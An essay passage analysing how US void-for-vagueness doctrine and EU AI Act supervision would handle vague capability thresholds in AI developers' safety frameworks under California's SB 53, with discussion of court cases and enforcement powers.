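*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on anyone who illegally possessed a gun and had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to apply this clause to an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime and ignore what the defendant had actually done. The Supreme Court objected that the clause left unclear both how to estimate the risk of a crime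 and how much risk made it a violent felony. The first problem was mainly underspecification, since the law gave no way to choose the ordinary case, and the second was the vagueness of "serious".

The Court struck the clause down because of the two problems together. It accepted that a law could apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. It rejected the argument that a vague law is valid as long as some cases clearly fall under it.

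Uplift thresholds resemble the clause in *Johnson*, because evaluators have to imagine a typical novice and estimate how much a model would help. A statute that punished companies for releasing any model with "significant uplift", without specifying the novice or the baseline, would leave unclear both how to measure uplift and how much is significant. The statute would be easier to defend if it specified a test and left only "significant" vague.

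The doctrine also applies to some civil cases. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". The definition depended on a "substantial risk" of physical force, again in an imagined ordinary case, and the Court struck it down five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict criminal standard because deportation is so severe. The fifth, Neil Gorsuch, argued that civil laws generally deserve the same scrutiny, since many of them carry heavier penalties than minor crimes.

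The US Supreme Court usually tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation than in other laws, because companies can study the law and ask officials what it means. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) it upheld a local law that required shops to have a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. But in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) it set aside findings that broadcasters had aired indecent material, because the regulator had changed its policy on brief expletives and nudity without warning them.

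A developer would probably struggle to use the void-for-vagueness doctrine against its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework, because the penalties are civil and the developer is a large company with lawyers. It also chose the framework's words and can change them, so it can hardly claim it had no notice of them. The concern about arbitrary enforcement is more serious. If every developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, an Attorney General could sue an unpopular company and ignore a rival that did the same thing.

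The doctrine protects people whom the state accuses, but it does not supply a better threshold for everyone else. If a court strikes down a vague duty to add safeguards, developers have no such duty until the legislature writes a new one.

Courts need the doctrine less for ordinary ambiguity, because they can choose a reading. In criminal cases, the rule of lenity requires them to choose the milder one if real doubt remains. If a court ruled that deaths and serious injuries count together under SB 53, every developer would know how to count them. But a court that replaced "serious potential risk" with a risk of 20% would be setting a figure that the legislature never chose.

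Courts sometimes narrow a vague law to its clear cases. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against schemes to deprive others of "honest services" but limited it to bribes and kickbacks. It could do so because most earlier cases had involved one or the other. There are no comparable court decisions about uplift from AI models.

### Developer-defined tiers in the European Union

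The European Union also lets developers define their own thresholds, but its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The Act's definition of this term is at least as vague as anything in OpenAI's frameworks. It covers risks that are specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety or "society as a whole".

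The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to set tiers for each risk they identify, based on model capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Signatories must also explain why staying within a tier makes the risk acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, they can use other criteria.

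The Code explains some features of OpenAI's newer framework. The framework's phrases "measurable thresholds" and "risk estimates and other suitable metrics" are close to the Code's language. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider, but OpenAI has no tiers for it and describes its approach as exploratory. For EU purposes, the public document is a summary of a fuller one, so the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may have unpublished definitions.

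Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers weaken the incentive to promise little. Suppose a developer's highest tier covers only models that could disable an entire continent's electricity supply. A Californian court would ask whether the developer had followed its framework, and the developer might have followed it perfectly. The Commission could still find that the tier was too lax to meet the developer's duty under the Act. The developer also has a reason to make its tiers precise, because it must persuade a regulator that they are measurable.

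European supervision also has weaknesses. A developer can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, and try to show compliance in another way. The Commission negotiates with each company separately, so it could accept a cutoff from one that it would reject from another, and rivals might never learn of the difference. It has had these powers for only a few months, so it isn't yet clear whether it will challenge a developer's wording before something goes wrong.

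### Who can correct a clause, and when

SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a framework before it takes effect. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office might notice a gap in these summaries, but it can't order a developer to rewrite a threshold under SB 53. An unclear clause can therefore stay in force until the developer amends it or the Attorney General sues.

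| Arrangement | Ambiguity | Missing condition | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit under SB 53 | A court chooses a reading | A court may infer the condition from the rest of the framework | A court decides one case |
| Unfair-competition or nuisance suit | May not matter | May not matter | A court applies its own standard, which is also vague |
| Vagueness challenge | Rarely applies | Can add to the case against a law | A court can strike a law down |
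| EU supervision | The Commission can ask the developer which reading it means | The Commission can ask for the condition | The Commission can object to a tier that isn't measurable |

A lawsuit under SB 53 is better suited to resolving ambiguity than vagueness or underspecification. If the Attorney General had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court could have decided whether OpenAI's duty depended on long-range autonomy, and the answer would have applied to every later model under the same clause. But the ruling would have come long after the release. OpenAI has since designated a framework that omits the clause, so a ruling now would settle less.

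Courts are less suited to filling in missing conditions. A judge who has to measure "substantial capability uplift" can look for a baseline elsewhere in the framework. If there isn't one, she may have to choose between inventing one and finding that the state hasn't proved a breach. The Commission can ask the developer for its baseline before the model is released. The answer would be most useful to others if the developer published it.

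When a threshold is vague, both systems leave someone to judge whether a model meets it. An American court would decide whether one model's uplift was substantial and publish its reasons, and later courts could use the decision as an example. The Commission could act sooner and consider several companies' models together, but it might not publish its reasoning.

California could get some of the benefit of early supervision by amending SB 53 to require that developers specify, for every threshold, the baseline, the users and the state of the safeguards during testing. California wouldn't have to choose any of these values or decide how much uplift is too much. A developer that omitted one would breach the law as soon as it published its framework, and the Attorney General could prove the breach from the document alone.
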